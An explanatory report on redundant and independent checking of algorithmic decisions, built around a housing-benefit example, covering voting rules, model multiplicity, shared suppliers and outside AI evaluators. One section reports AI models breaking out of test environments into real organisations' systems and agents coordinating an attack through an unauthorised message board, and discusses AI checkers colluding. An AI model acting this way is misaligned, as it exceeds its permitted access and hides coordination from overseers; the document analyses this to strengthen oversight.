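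If each institution uses a different model, one institution wrongly refuses everyone whose normal score is between 60 and 90, but the other two still accept them. If all three institutions use the average, every score falls by 10 points, and all three refuse applicants whose normal score is between 60 and 70. Averaging makes the error smaller but spreads it to every institution. Using the middle score instead would avoid this particular failure, because two of the three models still produce the normal score.

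No method of combining the models protects against the ensemble's operator. If the operator or an intruder changes the formula to favour one supplier's model, the change affects all three institutions at once. The institutions could reduce this risk by each running their own copy of the ensemble and setting their own threshold, although they would still depend on the same suppliers and data.

Creel and Hellman's proposed law might well prohibit one company from running such an ensemble for a whole sector, even if the ensemble combined models from a dozen suppliers. But the law could allow a dozen companies to sell products that all adapt the same pretrained model.

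## How can systems run by different institutions check one another?

An agency can decide claims itself while another institution's system checks each decision and can stop it. This prevents the agency from having sole control over every decision, as the operator of an ensemble does. The two institutions must agree on how many flags stop a decision, who settles a disagreement, and what happens to the claimant in the meantime.

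### How many flags should stop a decision?

Suppose each checking system independently misses 10% of wrong decisions and flags 5% of right ones. If a flag from either of two checkers stops a decision, both miss 0.1², or 1%, of wrong decisions, but at least one flags 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of right ones. If both must flag a decision to stop it, they falsely stop only 0.05², or 0.25%, of right decisions but let through 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of wrong ones. With three checkers, at least two of which must flag a decision to stop it, 2.8% of wrong decisions get through and 0.7% of right ones are falsely stopped.

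Most decisions are right, so wrongly stopping even a small share of them produces many false stops. The table shows what happens to 100,000 decisions if 1,000 are wrong.

| What stops a decision | Wrong decisions missed | Right decisions stopped | Share of stopped decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag from the only checker | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| A flag from either of two | 10 | 9,653 | 9% |
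| Flags from both of two | 190 | 248 | 77% |
| Flags from any two of three | 28 | 718 | 58% |

Stopping on either of two flags catches 18 more wrong decisions than requiring two flags out of three, but it also stops 8,935 more right ones, or nearly 500 for each extra error caught. That may be worthwhile if a stop only delays a letter by a day, but it would not be if a stop suspended someone's rent money.

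These figures assume that the checkers err independently. If a fifth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both, the beta-factor formula gives 0.08² + 0.02, so stopping a decision when either checker flags it misses 2.6% of wrong decisions instead of 1%. Shared false alarms mainly affect the rule that requires both flags. If a fifth of false alarms have a common cause, that rule stops about 1.2% of right decisions, more than four times as many as when false alarms are independent.

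### An arrangement for the housing agency

The agency's existing system could go on deciding claims while an ombudsman's office runs a single checker. The tribunal that hears benefit appeals would know the law at least as well, but it would end up hearing appeals against decisions that its own system had passed. The arrangement could work like this:

1. The agency's system calculates an award from the claim form and employers' payroll reports, and the agency holds the letter.
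2. The agency tells the ombudsman's office who has claimed and for what period, but not what it proposes to pay. The ombudsman's system gets bank statements and rent records directly and makes its own estimate. Its developers have designed it to find people who would get too little.
3. A short program compares the two figures. If the agency's award is higher than the ombudsman's estimate, or no more than £5 a week lower, the letter goes out. Otherwise it waits.
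4. A caseworker examines the claim, contacts the claimant if necessary and records a decision with reasons. The ombudsman can refer that decision to the tribunal.
5. While the claim waits, an existing award continues and a new claimant gets a provisional payment. If the share of held letters suddenly jumps, or the ombudsman's system stops working, the agency sends no letters that refuse or reduce an award until someone has found out why.

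The comparison program handles every claim, so it should be short enough for both institutions to read and test. The £5 margin keeps small rounding differences from delaying letters. The arrangement does not check for overpayments, which the agency already has a financial reason to find.

The ombudsman could inspect the agency's code instead of running a second system, but this only works for simple algorithms. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, compare an algorithm to a car mechanic, whose customers can't tell whether a repair was necessary. A trusted auditor can't read a mechanic's thoughts but could be given an algorithm's code and data. Even with both, though, an expert may not understand how a complex learned model reaches its decisions.

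Dowding and Taylor want institutions that help people evaluate algorithms and choose among them. They are writing about users who have some say in which algorithm they use. A tenant can't choose a different housing-benefit agency, so someone else has to compare the algorithms on the tenant's behalf.

### What separate data and separate objectives add

Separate data help when the agency's records are wrong, as HMRC's travel records were. A checking system that used the same records would have had little basis for flagging wrongful suspensions, however carefully its developers had designed it to find them.

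The four-weekly payday is different because the records are correct. The claimant's bank statements also show two wages in one month, so a checker that used them with the agency's monthly rule would stop the award too. Developers looking for wrongful refusals would probably find this case among successful appeals, and could then have their system compare the month with the rest of the year. Many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, but the ombudsman could find some of these cases by having people recheck a random sample of refusals.

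US mortgage lenders have traditionally used scores based on separate data but similar methods. They obtained three credit scores for an applicant, each based on a different credit bureau's records, and used the middle one. A mistake in one bureau's file can't push the middle score outside the range of the other two. But one company, Fair Isaac, supplied the formulas behind all three scores, so a tendency to undervalue people with short credit histories could affect all of them.

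Systems with different objectives can also reach different decisions when the facts are uncertain. Suppose both systems estimate a 60% chance that a claimant's savings are over the limit. If a wrongful award and a wrongful refusal count equally, it is better to refuse when that chance is above 50%. If a wrongful refusal counts three times as much, the threshold rises to 75%. The agency's system might use the lower threshold and the ombudsman's the higher one. The first would then refuse this claimant and the second would not, although their estimates are the same, and the caseworker would have no error to find. The two institutions should agree on a policy for such cases, or the result will depend on which caseworker opens the file.

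The ombudsman's objective also has to penalize false flags. If the office counted only the wrongful refusals its system found, the system could get a perfect score by flagging every refusal.

### Why the checker should answer before it sees the result

Suppose the ombudsman's developers gave their system the agency's proposed award as one of its inputs and trained it to predict the right award. The agency is right 99% of the time, so the system could be 99% accurate by copying the proposed award. It would do very well in an ordinary test but catch none of the agency's errors.

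Partial copying is harder to notice. If a checker adopts the agency's answer on a fifth of claims and works out the rest itself, it misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, of wrong decisions instead of 10%. Its false flag rate also falls, from 5% to 4%, so a manager who looked only at complaints about false flags would think the checker had improved.

Even if the checker cannot see the proposed award, it can repeat the agency's mistakes if the agency prepares its data. If the agency supplied an income figure it had already calculated, the payday error would affect both systems, whereas the checker could calculate income itself from the payslips.

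Some checks need the first system's result. The safety bag in Austria's railway interlocking needs the proposed command so it can test it against its own safety rules. A benefit checker can also test a proposed award against fixed rules, such as one that holds any letter reducing an award when yearly earnings have hardly changed. The danger of giving the checker the first result is greatest when the checker is a person or a system trained on past cases. An institution that wants both kinds of check can have the checker record its own estimate before it receives the agency's figure and reasons.

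### The person who settles a disagreement

Many governments already require a person to oversee decisions that involve algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposed laws and other policy documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies also give agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms and let them blame frontline staff for the algorithms' mistakes.

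People sometimes improve an algorithm's results, but an agency can't assume that its caseworkers will. Dowding and Taylor cite Hekler and colleagues (2019), who found that a neural network's classifications of suspected skin cancer images were more accurate when combined with people's judgements. But Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere (2021) found that letting people overrule a model made the detection of deceptive statements less accurate.

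The housing caseworker has two different figures in front of her, so she can't just accept what the computer recommends, as someone reviewing a single algorithm's recommendation could. But if most flags turn out to be false, she may start siding with the agency out of habit.

Suppose the caseworker wrongly upholds a fifth of the wrong decisions that reach her and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones. With the error rates used earlier, a single checker leaves 379 wrong decisions out of 100,000, compared with 1,000 if nobody checks. Adding a second checker and stopping a decision when either flags it leaves 401. The second checker finds 90 more errors, of which the caseworker corrects 72, but she makes 94 new mistakes on the extra right decisions she reviews. Requiring both flags leaves 357 wrong decisions, and requiring two out of three leaves 237. Stopping on either flag misses the fewest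 errors before the caseworker's review, but it leaves the most wrong decisions of the four checking rules, even if the much larger number of files doesn't make her less careful.

These rates are invented, but an agency can measure its own by mixing in claims whose right answers it already knows. It could also hide which system produced which figure, so that caseworkers have to look at the evidence. Green would require agencies to do such testing before they use an algorithm. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency must justify the algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and get approval after a public review. This would complement a system that checks individual decisions, because a review before launch can't catch a fault introduced by a later update.

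### What makes a checker independent?

Giving a checker a separate office and separate software won't help much if the agency it checks can cut its budget after an embarrassing report. Banks face a milder form of this problem. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance asking banks to have their models validated by people who neither developed nor used them, and who had enough influence to get the models changed. These validators usually still work for the bank, so this protects better against a developer's blind spots than against a decision by the bank's management.

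AI developers have begun to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Existing arrangements don't fully meet this standard. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers do give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's work would be much harder if a developer withdrew these.

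Developers also choose their evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" without uniform rules. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it isn't paid.

Control over information can limit a checker just as much. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights, and those with the lowest level of access need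 its approval to publish anything. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

To be independent, the housing ombudsman would need a budget that Parliament sets several years ahead and a head whom the benefits minister can't dismiss. It would also need the legal power to obtain records directly from banks, employers and schools, and to publish the agency's error rates without asking permission. This would reduce claimants' privacy, because a second institution would hold sensitive information about every one of them.

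If the ombudsman's system and the agency's system adapt the same pretrained model, they may share a weakness even if the two offices are entirely independent. The model's supplier could also disable both systems by withdrawing the model. The ombudsman's contract should therefore require a different pretrained model from the agency's, or a rules-based program that doesn't need one, and should require its supplier to give notice before changing what the system is built on.

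### Several developers, one evaluator

Organisations can also choose their checkers separately and end up with the same one. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run in simulations, and many used environments from one company, Irregular.

Two developers have published detailed statements. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, all in or around an Irregular test environment. Anthropic attributes them to a misunderstanding with Irregular about whether the environment had internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported an incident in a misconfigured Irregular environment and said Irregular had told it of related incidents at other developers.

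News reports are the main source on the involvement of two more developers, Meta and Google. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google confirmed three incidents from May. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues had led to the incidents at Google and the other developers.

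OpenAI says that Irregular was not involved in its models' attack on Hugging Face that summer, nor in the incidents in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It is also unclear how many of the incidents that did involve Irregular had the same cause. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different one. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents.

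At least four competing developers, each with its own staff and models, were therefore exposed to weaknesses at one supplier. In TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, the technology chief of the IT company Advania UK argues that the industry relies on a small, overstretched group of evaluators. The incidents were failures to contain a test, so they don't show that Irregular misjudged how dangerous any model was. But a mistake in its assessment methods could have affected the same developers.

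The problem also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic found all three of its incidents in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look, but the earliest dates from April. Sharing an evaluator then had one advantage, because Irregular could warn all the affected developers and correct its environments for everyone.

If the housing agency and the ombudsman hire the same consultancy to test both systems, they could both miss the same fault. For example, if none of the consultancy's test claims involved someone paid every four weeks, both systems could pass despite the payday fault.

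### Developers and AI systems that check each other

Competitors can also check one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. A rival has the expertise to find faults and a commercial interest in doing so, but it also has an incentive to exaggerate them, or to go easy in the hope of similar treatment. The models were already available to the public, so the tests could lead to corrections but couldn't delay a release.

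In *Plural AI* (2026), an interview from November, the computer scientist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam says he would like the whole AI community to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He considers the concentration of power the greatest risk from AI. He argues that competition among several companies is much less risky than a single dominant laboratory, and that models anyone can download reduce the risk further. He also thinks wide access would help people defend their own computer systems, although he expects attacks to get worse in the near term.

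In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam contrasts this with a future in which one extremely powerful AI keeps everyone safe. That would require trustworthy builders and an almost perfect design. With many AIs, he expects safety to come partly from the checks and balances among them. He says he would reconsider if he believed that one AI model alone could pose a material risk of human extinction. This concession is important because checks that limit most harms may come too late to prevent extinction.

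Craig Kaplan, who has worked on intelligent systems since the 1980s, thinks a network of AI systems is safer because its members can check each other's work faster than people can think, according to Shapira in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*.

Leading models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and AI judges tend to favor models similar to themselves, so a hundred AI checkers could provide much less protection than a hundred independent ones. This weakens Naam's argument about mistakes, but his argument about power still partly holds. Even if two companies' models were identical, the head of one company couldn't order the other company's model to approve a decision.

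The other reply is that AI systems might cooperate instead of checking each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. The agents cooperated without being asked to, but they all came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence that a checker from another company would join in.

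AI systems also differ from the officials in a government with separate powers. An official who wants to seize more power needs help from many other people, any of whom can refuse or raise the alarm. A single AI model can run as thousands of copies, which may have no reason to refuse one another. Using separate developers gives some protection, provided that the systems that check one another run on different models.

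Two narrow systems that calculate housing benefit are unlikely to collude, and the agency can easily reduce the risk further. It can restrict the comparison program to passing on only amounts of money, so that neither system can send the other a message. The ombudsman can also insert deliberately wrong awards into the comparison, without telling whoever runs the checker, and count how many of the resulting letters the program holds back.

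## What is lost when separate systems decide differently?

An agency that makes its systems fail on different claims also makes them disagree more often. For yes-or-no decisions by two systems with the same error rate, the link is exact:

share of claims on which they disagree = 2 × (error rate − rate at which both are wrong).

This holds because the systems disagree only when one is wrong and the other is right. At the earlier error rate of 0.996%, two systems with the same hard claims are both wrong on 320 of 100,000 claims and disagree on about 1,350. Two systems with separate hard claims are both wrong on only 4 but disagree on about 1,985. Each shared error that the agency avoids adds two disagreements that someone has to settle.

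### Facts and aims

Some disagreements have a right answer. If one system records March wages of £800 and another £1,600, a caseworker can check the payslips to see which figure is wrong.

Suppose two systems agree about everything a tenant earns and owes. One refuses her a discretionary payment because she could move to a cheaper flat, while the other grants it because moving would take her children out of their school. A caseworker could find no mistake in either decision, because the first system's designers cared more about saving public money and the second's cared more about keeping families settled.

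Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe how university admissions officers put together a class that serves several competing goals, so there is often no correct answer to check a single admission against.

The agency can often tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by giving both systems the same checked facts and running them again. If they agree, the records caused the disagreement. If they still differ, someone has to compare their rules and weights, which may reveal a coding error. If it doesn't, the agency has to choose a policy. A majority vote is a poor way to choose, because it only counts how many suppliers preferred each aim.

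### When the votes contradict one another

Voting can cause problems even when the systems differ only on facts. Suppose a tenant qualifies if she lives in the area and has a low enough income, and three systems assess both conditions.

| | Lives in the area? | Income low enough? | Award? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System B | Yes | No | No |
| System C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

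The majority's answers can be inconsistent even when each system's own answers are consistent. Most systems may accept each condition for a claim, yet most may reject the claim itself. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that other voting rules have the same problem. They wanted the collective answers to be complete (every question gets an answer), consistent (no question gets both a yes and a no) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). They also set three conditions for the rule that produces those answers:

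- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of answers the systems could give, provided each system's own answers are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which system gave which set of answers.
- Systematicity: the collective answer to a question depends only on the systems' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

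Their theorem is that no rule can meet all of these requirements when the questions include two separate conditions and whether both hold. The table is enough to prove this for three systems. Exactly two systems accept each of the statements "she lives in the area", "her income is low enough" and "she doesn't meet both conditions". Under anonymity and systematicity, the rule must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule rejects all three, it must accept that she meets both conditions even though it has rejected that she lives in the area, which is also a contradiction.

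In practice the agency has to give something up. If it has the systems vote on each condition and works out the award from the results, it gives up systematicity, because the award no longer depends on the systems' own decisions about it. The tenant in the table gets her money although two of the three systems would refuse it. With a third condition, such as a limit on savings, each system might find a different condition unmet. All three would then refuse the claim, but the vote on conditions would still grant it.

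If the agency votes only on the outcome, it gives up completeness because it doesn't decide whether each condition is met. It refuses the tenant, but it can't truthfully write that most of its systems classified her as living elsewhere, or that most classified her as earning too much.

The two methods also have different error rates. If each system is right about each condition 90% of the time and all errors are independent, a vote on conditions wrongly refuses 5.5% of eligible tenants, while a vote on outcomes wrongly refuses 9.5%. Among tenants who live in the area but earn too much, a vote on conditions wrongly pays 2.7%, and a vote on outcomes wrongly pays 2.3%. Voting on conditions looks better for a benefit, where a wrongful refusal can make someone lose their home.

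Voting on each condition separately requires every system to report on the same conditions, which a model that produces a single score can't do. It also leaves developers less freedom, as Avizienis and Lyu's detailed specification did. Somebody also has to choose the conditions. Whether a tenant lives in the area might depend on where she sleeps and whether her stay is permanent, and voting on those questions separately could change the result again. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which questions should come first.

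They also discuss ways to avoid contradictions while keeping the same voting rule for every question. One is to accept an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of the voters support it, where k is the number of questions. The table has three questions, so an answer needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three systems must support it. No answer gets that support, so the whole claim goes to a caseworker.

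Majority voting is also safe if the systems can be ordered so that, on every question, all those answering yes are on one side of all those answering no. The middle system then agrees with the majority on every question. Such an ordering exists when systems differ only in strictness, but it may not exist when they object to a claim for different reasons, and systems of this second kind are the most useful for catching one another's errors.

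### Two neighbours, two systems

Treating like cases alike means giving two people different decisions only if they differ in a relevant way. An agency that sends half its claims to each of two systems breaks this rule whenever the systems disagree. With the first pair above, about 1,350 of every 100,000 claimants would get a result that depended on which system handled their claim, and the total number of errors would be the same as with one system.

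The split does limit the damage from a fault in one system. If only one system has the payday fault, about half of the people with two paydays in a month keep their benefit. The agency might also notice that one system is stopping far more awards than the other. If one faulty system decided every case, it would treat these claimants alike by stopping all their benefits, so consistency isn't worth much by itself.

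A joint decision avoids the unequal routing, but the agency still has to explain why it chose these systems when equally accurate ones might have decided differently.

### Equally good models that disagree

Models that are about equally accurate overall can give different predictions for the same person, a problem researchers call predictive multiplicity. A Rashomon set is the group of models whose error rates are within a chosen margin of the best model's. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

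Lee and colleagues trained two models to predict which applicants a university would admit, one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. The models were similarly accurate, and their average scores on a ten-point scale were almost identical. But the models gave different scores to 73.2% of 19,545 applicants, with an average difference of 1.49 points across all of them.

The amount of disagreement between models depends on how one measures it. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 models to predict which people leaving prison in Catalonia would return within five years. Two models chosen at random agreed about a random prisoner 91% of the time. But all 78 agreed about only 70% of prisoners or so, and for the remaining 30%, roughly, the prediction depended on which model was used.

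Counting every person who would get a different decision from another good model can exaggerate the problem. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) notes that it is often trivial to build a model that performs almost identically to another except on one individual. This is a reason to prefer measures based on how often models disagree.

Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could disagree about as many as 60%, if they were never wrong about the same person. Singh and Castillo worked out this worst case for any number of models and found that their own models agreed much more than that, because they were largely wrong about the same prisoners. Shared errors make predictions consistent, but they also mean that one model would be a poor check on another.

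### Does the choice of model make a decision arbitrary?

Someone refused by one model can reasonably object if an equally accurate model would have accepted them. US credit law requires lenders to justify refusals, and *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports the argument that this is harder when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) raises the same concern about medicine, where relying on one model exposes some patients to arbitrary predictions, though more accurate models reduce the problem.

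How much an arbitrary decision matters depends on whether the person can apply elsewhere. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) consider arbitrariness more serious in law and medicine than in hiring, because a job applicant can usually try another employer. Creel and Hellman's more relaxed view of individual arbitrary decisions therefore fits hiring better than housing benefit, which only one agency awards.

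Calling a decision arbitrary is the wrong complaint for some claims, though. Stopping someone's benefit because of two paydays is a mistake, even if every model does it. The complaint is stronger where the evidence leaves real doubt, such as about whether two people who share a flat are a couple.

An arbitrary score also does not necessarily lead to an arbitrary decision. Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of their two models' scores admissions officers saw. Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A modest effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 1.1 points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase that large would raise their chances by about a quarter. The officers also had essays and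 recommendation letters, and no applicant was automatically admitted or rejected based on a score. A caseworker who has little information besides two conflicting scores might rely on them more.

People seem to care less about whether equally good models disagree than about how an organisation handles the disagreement. Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 people about decisions such as tax audits and tumour detection. Learning that a second, equally good model disagreed with the first did not measurably change respondents' overall ratings of fairness. But they preferred to have a human expert settle the disagreement, strongly opposed simply using the original model, and liked a random choice least.

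### The case for a lottery

Some philosophers nevertheless defend random choice. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from John Broome's theory of fairness. In this theory, a person has a claim to something if they are owed it as a matter of fairness. When there isn't enough for everyone with a claim, people with stronger claims should have a better chance, but those with weaker claims should still have some chance.

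Suppose a charity has one flat and two families need it, with claims of strength 0.6 and 0.4. A weighted lottery gives them chances of 60% and 40%, while a ranking always gives the flat to the first family, even if its claim scores higher only because of which model was chosen. Jain and colleagues also argue that randomness can stop many institutions from refusing the same person, and that ranking people strictly means treating uncertain predictions as more certain than they are.

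The argument for a lottery depends on scarcity. Jain and colleagues count welfare benefits as scarce, but if the law entitles everyone who qualifies, the agency can pay every valid claim, and a lottery would leave some unpaid for no reason. Assigning claims to systems at random is easier to justify as a temporary experiment to learn whether one system makes more mistakes than the other.

### Choosing the most lenient system

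Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any model in the pool. They appeal to the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and note that each score still comes from one model that an official can explain.

In their test, single models fitted for accuracy wrongly labelled 43% of those who did not return to prison as likely to return, and missed 17% of those who did. The lowest-risk rule wrongly labelled 28% and missed 31%. The pool's models were also selected to have similar error rates across groups, so the rule may not account for the whole change. The rule still missed far fewer returning prisoners than the system now in use in Catalonia, which missed 84%.

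For the housing agency, the same rule would mean paying a claim whenever any system approves it. This protects eligible tenants, but a single faulty system that approved everyone would override all the others. If the agency instead paid only when every system approved, a single faulty system that refused everyone would block every award.

The danger is greater if the agency can choose a system after seeing the results. It could use the strict one when money is short and the lenient one for people it favours, and truthfully say each time that it followed an approved system.

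Developers can similarly misuse choice to pass an audit. Ganesh and colleagues describe how they can search through equally accurate models for one that scores well on a fairness test without being fair in practice. If each of 20 models has a 10% chance of passing by luck and the results are independent, at least one will pass 88% of the time. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes an analysis in which even the same model could get very different fairness scores depending on design and evaluation choices. The agency can make this kind of selection harder by publishing its decision rule in advance and keeping every system's output.

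### Who answers for a joint decision?

Suppose all three systems refuse a claim and all three are wrong. If only one had approved it, the other two would still have outvoted it. Each supplier can therefore correctly say that its own mistake did not change the result. In a two-to-one refusal, either of the refusing systems could have changed the result, but they may have refused for different reasons.

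If the systems' outputs are averaged, the tenant may never learn that they differed. Meyer and colleagues warn that ensembles can hide disagreement this way and make an algorithm harder to challenge.

Advice to the tenant can also fail if the agency splits claims between systems. She may correct her wage record on one system's advice, reapply, and find that the other system rejects her claim because of her address. Ganesh and colleagues describe a similar problem when an organisation updates its model, because steps that would have met the old model's requirements may not meet the new one's.

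The agency can take responsibility for the whole decision. One official would answer for it, the letter would include a finding on each condition, and the file would contain every system's output. The agency could then recover money from a supplier under its contract, and the tenant wouldn't have to work out whose system had failed.

### The price of a second system

Suppose one system costs £2 million to build and £400,000 a year to maintain. Over ten years, one system would cost £6 million and three would cost £18 million, excluding the comparison program and caseworkers. Coding agents may make the programs cheaper to write, but someone still has to update and test all three systems whenever the law changes.

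Late updates also cause disagreements. If one of two suppliers is slow to install a new rule that affects 5% of claims, the systems could disagree on up to 5,000 of the next 100,000 claims for that reason alone, nearly four times the usual 1,350. The systems can also disagree if one reads the payroll records at midnight and the other reads them at six in the morning, after an employer has corrected them. Each system has worked properly on the data it had, as the Shuttle's backup computer did when it ignored data that arrived a cycle early.

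A margin that prevents false alarms can also hide real errors. With the £5-a-week margin in the ombudsman arrangement, a fault that underpaid 10,000 tenants by £4 a week would cost them about £2.1 million a year without delaying any letters.

### Two sellers and a $23 million book

Systems that react to one another can cause harm even when each does what its owner intended. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described how two Amazon sellers were pricing new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology. He worked out that one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to undercut it, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if anyone placed an order.

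Each full round multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. With one round a day, a $100 book would pass $23 million in 52 days. On 18 April, the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93. The next day, the first seller's price fell to $106.23.

Neither formula causes trouble if the competitor's price stays the same, so testing the two programs separately would not have revealed the problem. Rewriting one of them in another language would not have helped either.

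Benefit systems could form a loop as well. Suppose the agency suspends a tenant's award whenever the hardship fund has suspended its help to that tenant, and the fund follows the same rule about the agency. One false alarm at either institution would suspend both payments, and neither payment would resume until the other did. To prevent this, at least one institution has to decide from its own evidence.

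### Making the systems consistent again

The agency could give every supplier the same detailed specification and ask for different programs. All the systems would then apply one policy, and a disagreement would more often point to a programming error. But if the specification counts wages by calendar month, every program that follows it correctly will have the payday fault. Shared requirements may also make learned models more alike. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agreed so often partly because all had to meet the same constraints on fairness and on how each factor could affect the score.

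The agency could instead let one system make all the decisions and use different systems only to check them, as in the ombudsman arrangement. Neighbours' claims would then start from the same rules, and the agency would have one policy to explain. This is also cheaper if the checkers do a simpler job. However, the agency would again depend on a single system for every decision. Any error the checkers miss can affect every claim to which it applies, and if the deciding system breaks down, checkers that only make rough estimates can't replace it.

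A single appeals body lets the systems differ at first and corrects the results afterwards, but it helps only people who appeal. If 1,000 tenants are wrongly refused, 100 of them appeal, and the appeals body corrects 80 of those decisions, then 920 tenants are still wrongly refused.

The agency could help the rest by applying each ruling to everyone in the same position, but then the tribunal's mistakes would spread too. If it wrongly ruled that both payslips count in the month they arrive, every supplier would have to build that rule into its system, and models trained on appeal decisions would learn it. Until a higher court overturned the ruling, all the systems would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

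## How can buyers and regulators find weaknesses that separate systems share?

Comparing the outputs of several systems can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. To look for one, a buyer has to find out what each product is built on or test the products on cases whose right answers people have already worked out.

*The AI resilience challenge*, a report that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published in November 2026, distinguishes concentration from correlation. As Cueto (2026) explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, concentration means that organisations rely on common providers, models or infrastructure, so one disruption can affect many of them. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because their data, architecture or decision logic are alike, even if they have no supplier in common. Buyers and regulators can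 find concentration by checking contracts and technical documents, but correlation often shows up only in the systems' mistakes.

### Tracing dependencies

The agency can start by asking each supplier which model, data, cloud provider, evaluator and specification its product relies on. It then has to ask those companies about their own suppliers, because a product sold under one company's brand may run on another company's model. If the agency and the ombudsman's office both do this, they can compare the answers to find dependencies their systems share.

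| Layer | Agency's system | Ombudsman's system | What could affect both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Company A | Company B | Nothing at this layer |
| Pretrained model | Model M, from its developer | Model M, through a reseller | M misreads a regulation, or its developer withdraws it |
| Income data | Employers' payroll reports | Bank statements | Nothing at this layer |
| Cloud provider | Provider C, London | Provider C, Dublin | C's login service fails |
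| Evaluator | Consultancy D | Consultancy D | D's test claims omit people paid every four weeks |
| Specification | The agency's guidance | The agency's guidance | The guidance counts income by calendar month |

The two offices bought from different companies, but their systems share four of the six layers. A cloud failure would stop both systems, and everyone would notice. The monthly rule in the guidance is more dangerous because both systems would keep running and produce the same wrong award.

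A shared part can matter greatly even if it rarely fails. Suppose each of two systems is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for about 30 seconds a year. If half of each system's downtime came from the same cloud failures, both would be down together for more than four hours a year.

Many financial firms in Britain depend on the same few suppliers. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 118 firms about their use of AI. The three most common providers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). If two firms chose at random in these proportions, they would have the same cloud provider at least 18%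 of the time and the same model provider at least 6% of the time. These minimums assume that the top three have equal shares, and the chance is higher if one of them dominates.

The survey counted the suppliers that firms named, so it could miss a model underneath a named product. Many firms may not know which model a product uses. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 46% of firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used. The share of AI uses provided by outside suppliers rose from 17% in 2022 to a third in 2024, so the 2024 figures may already be out of date. The Bank and the FCA scheduled another survey for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

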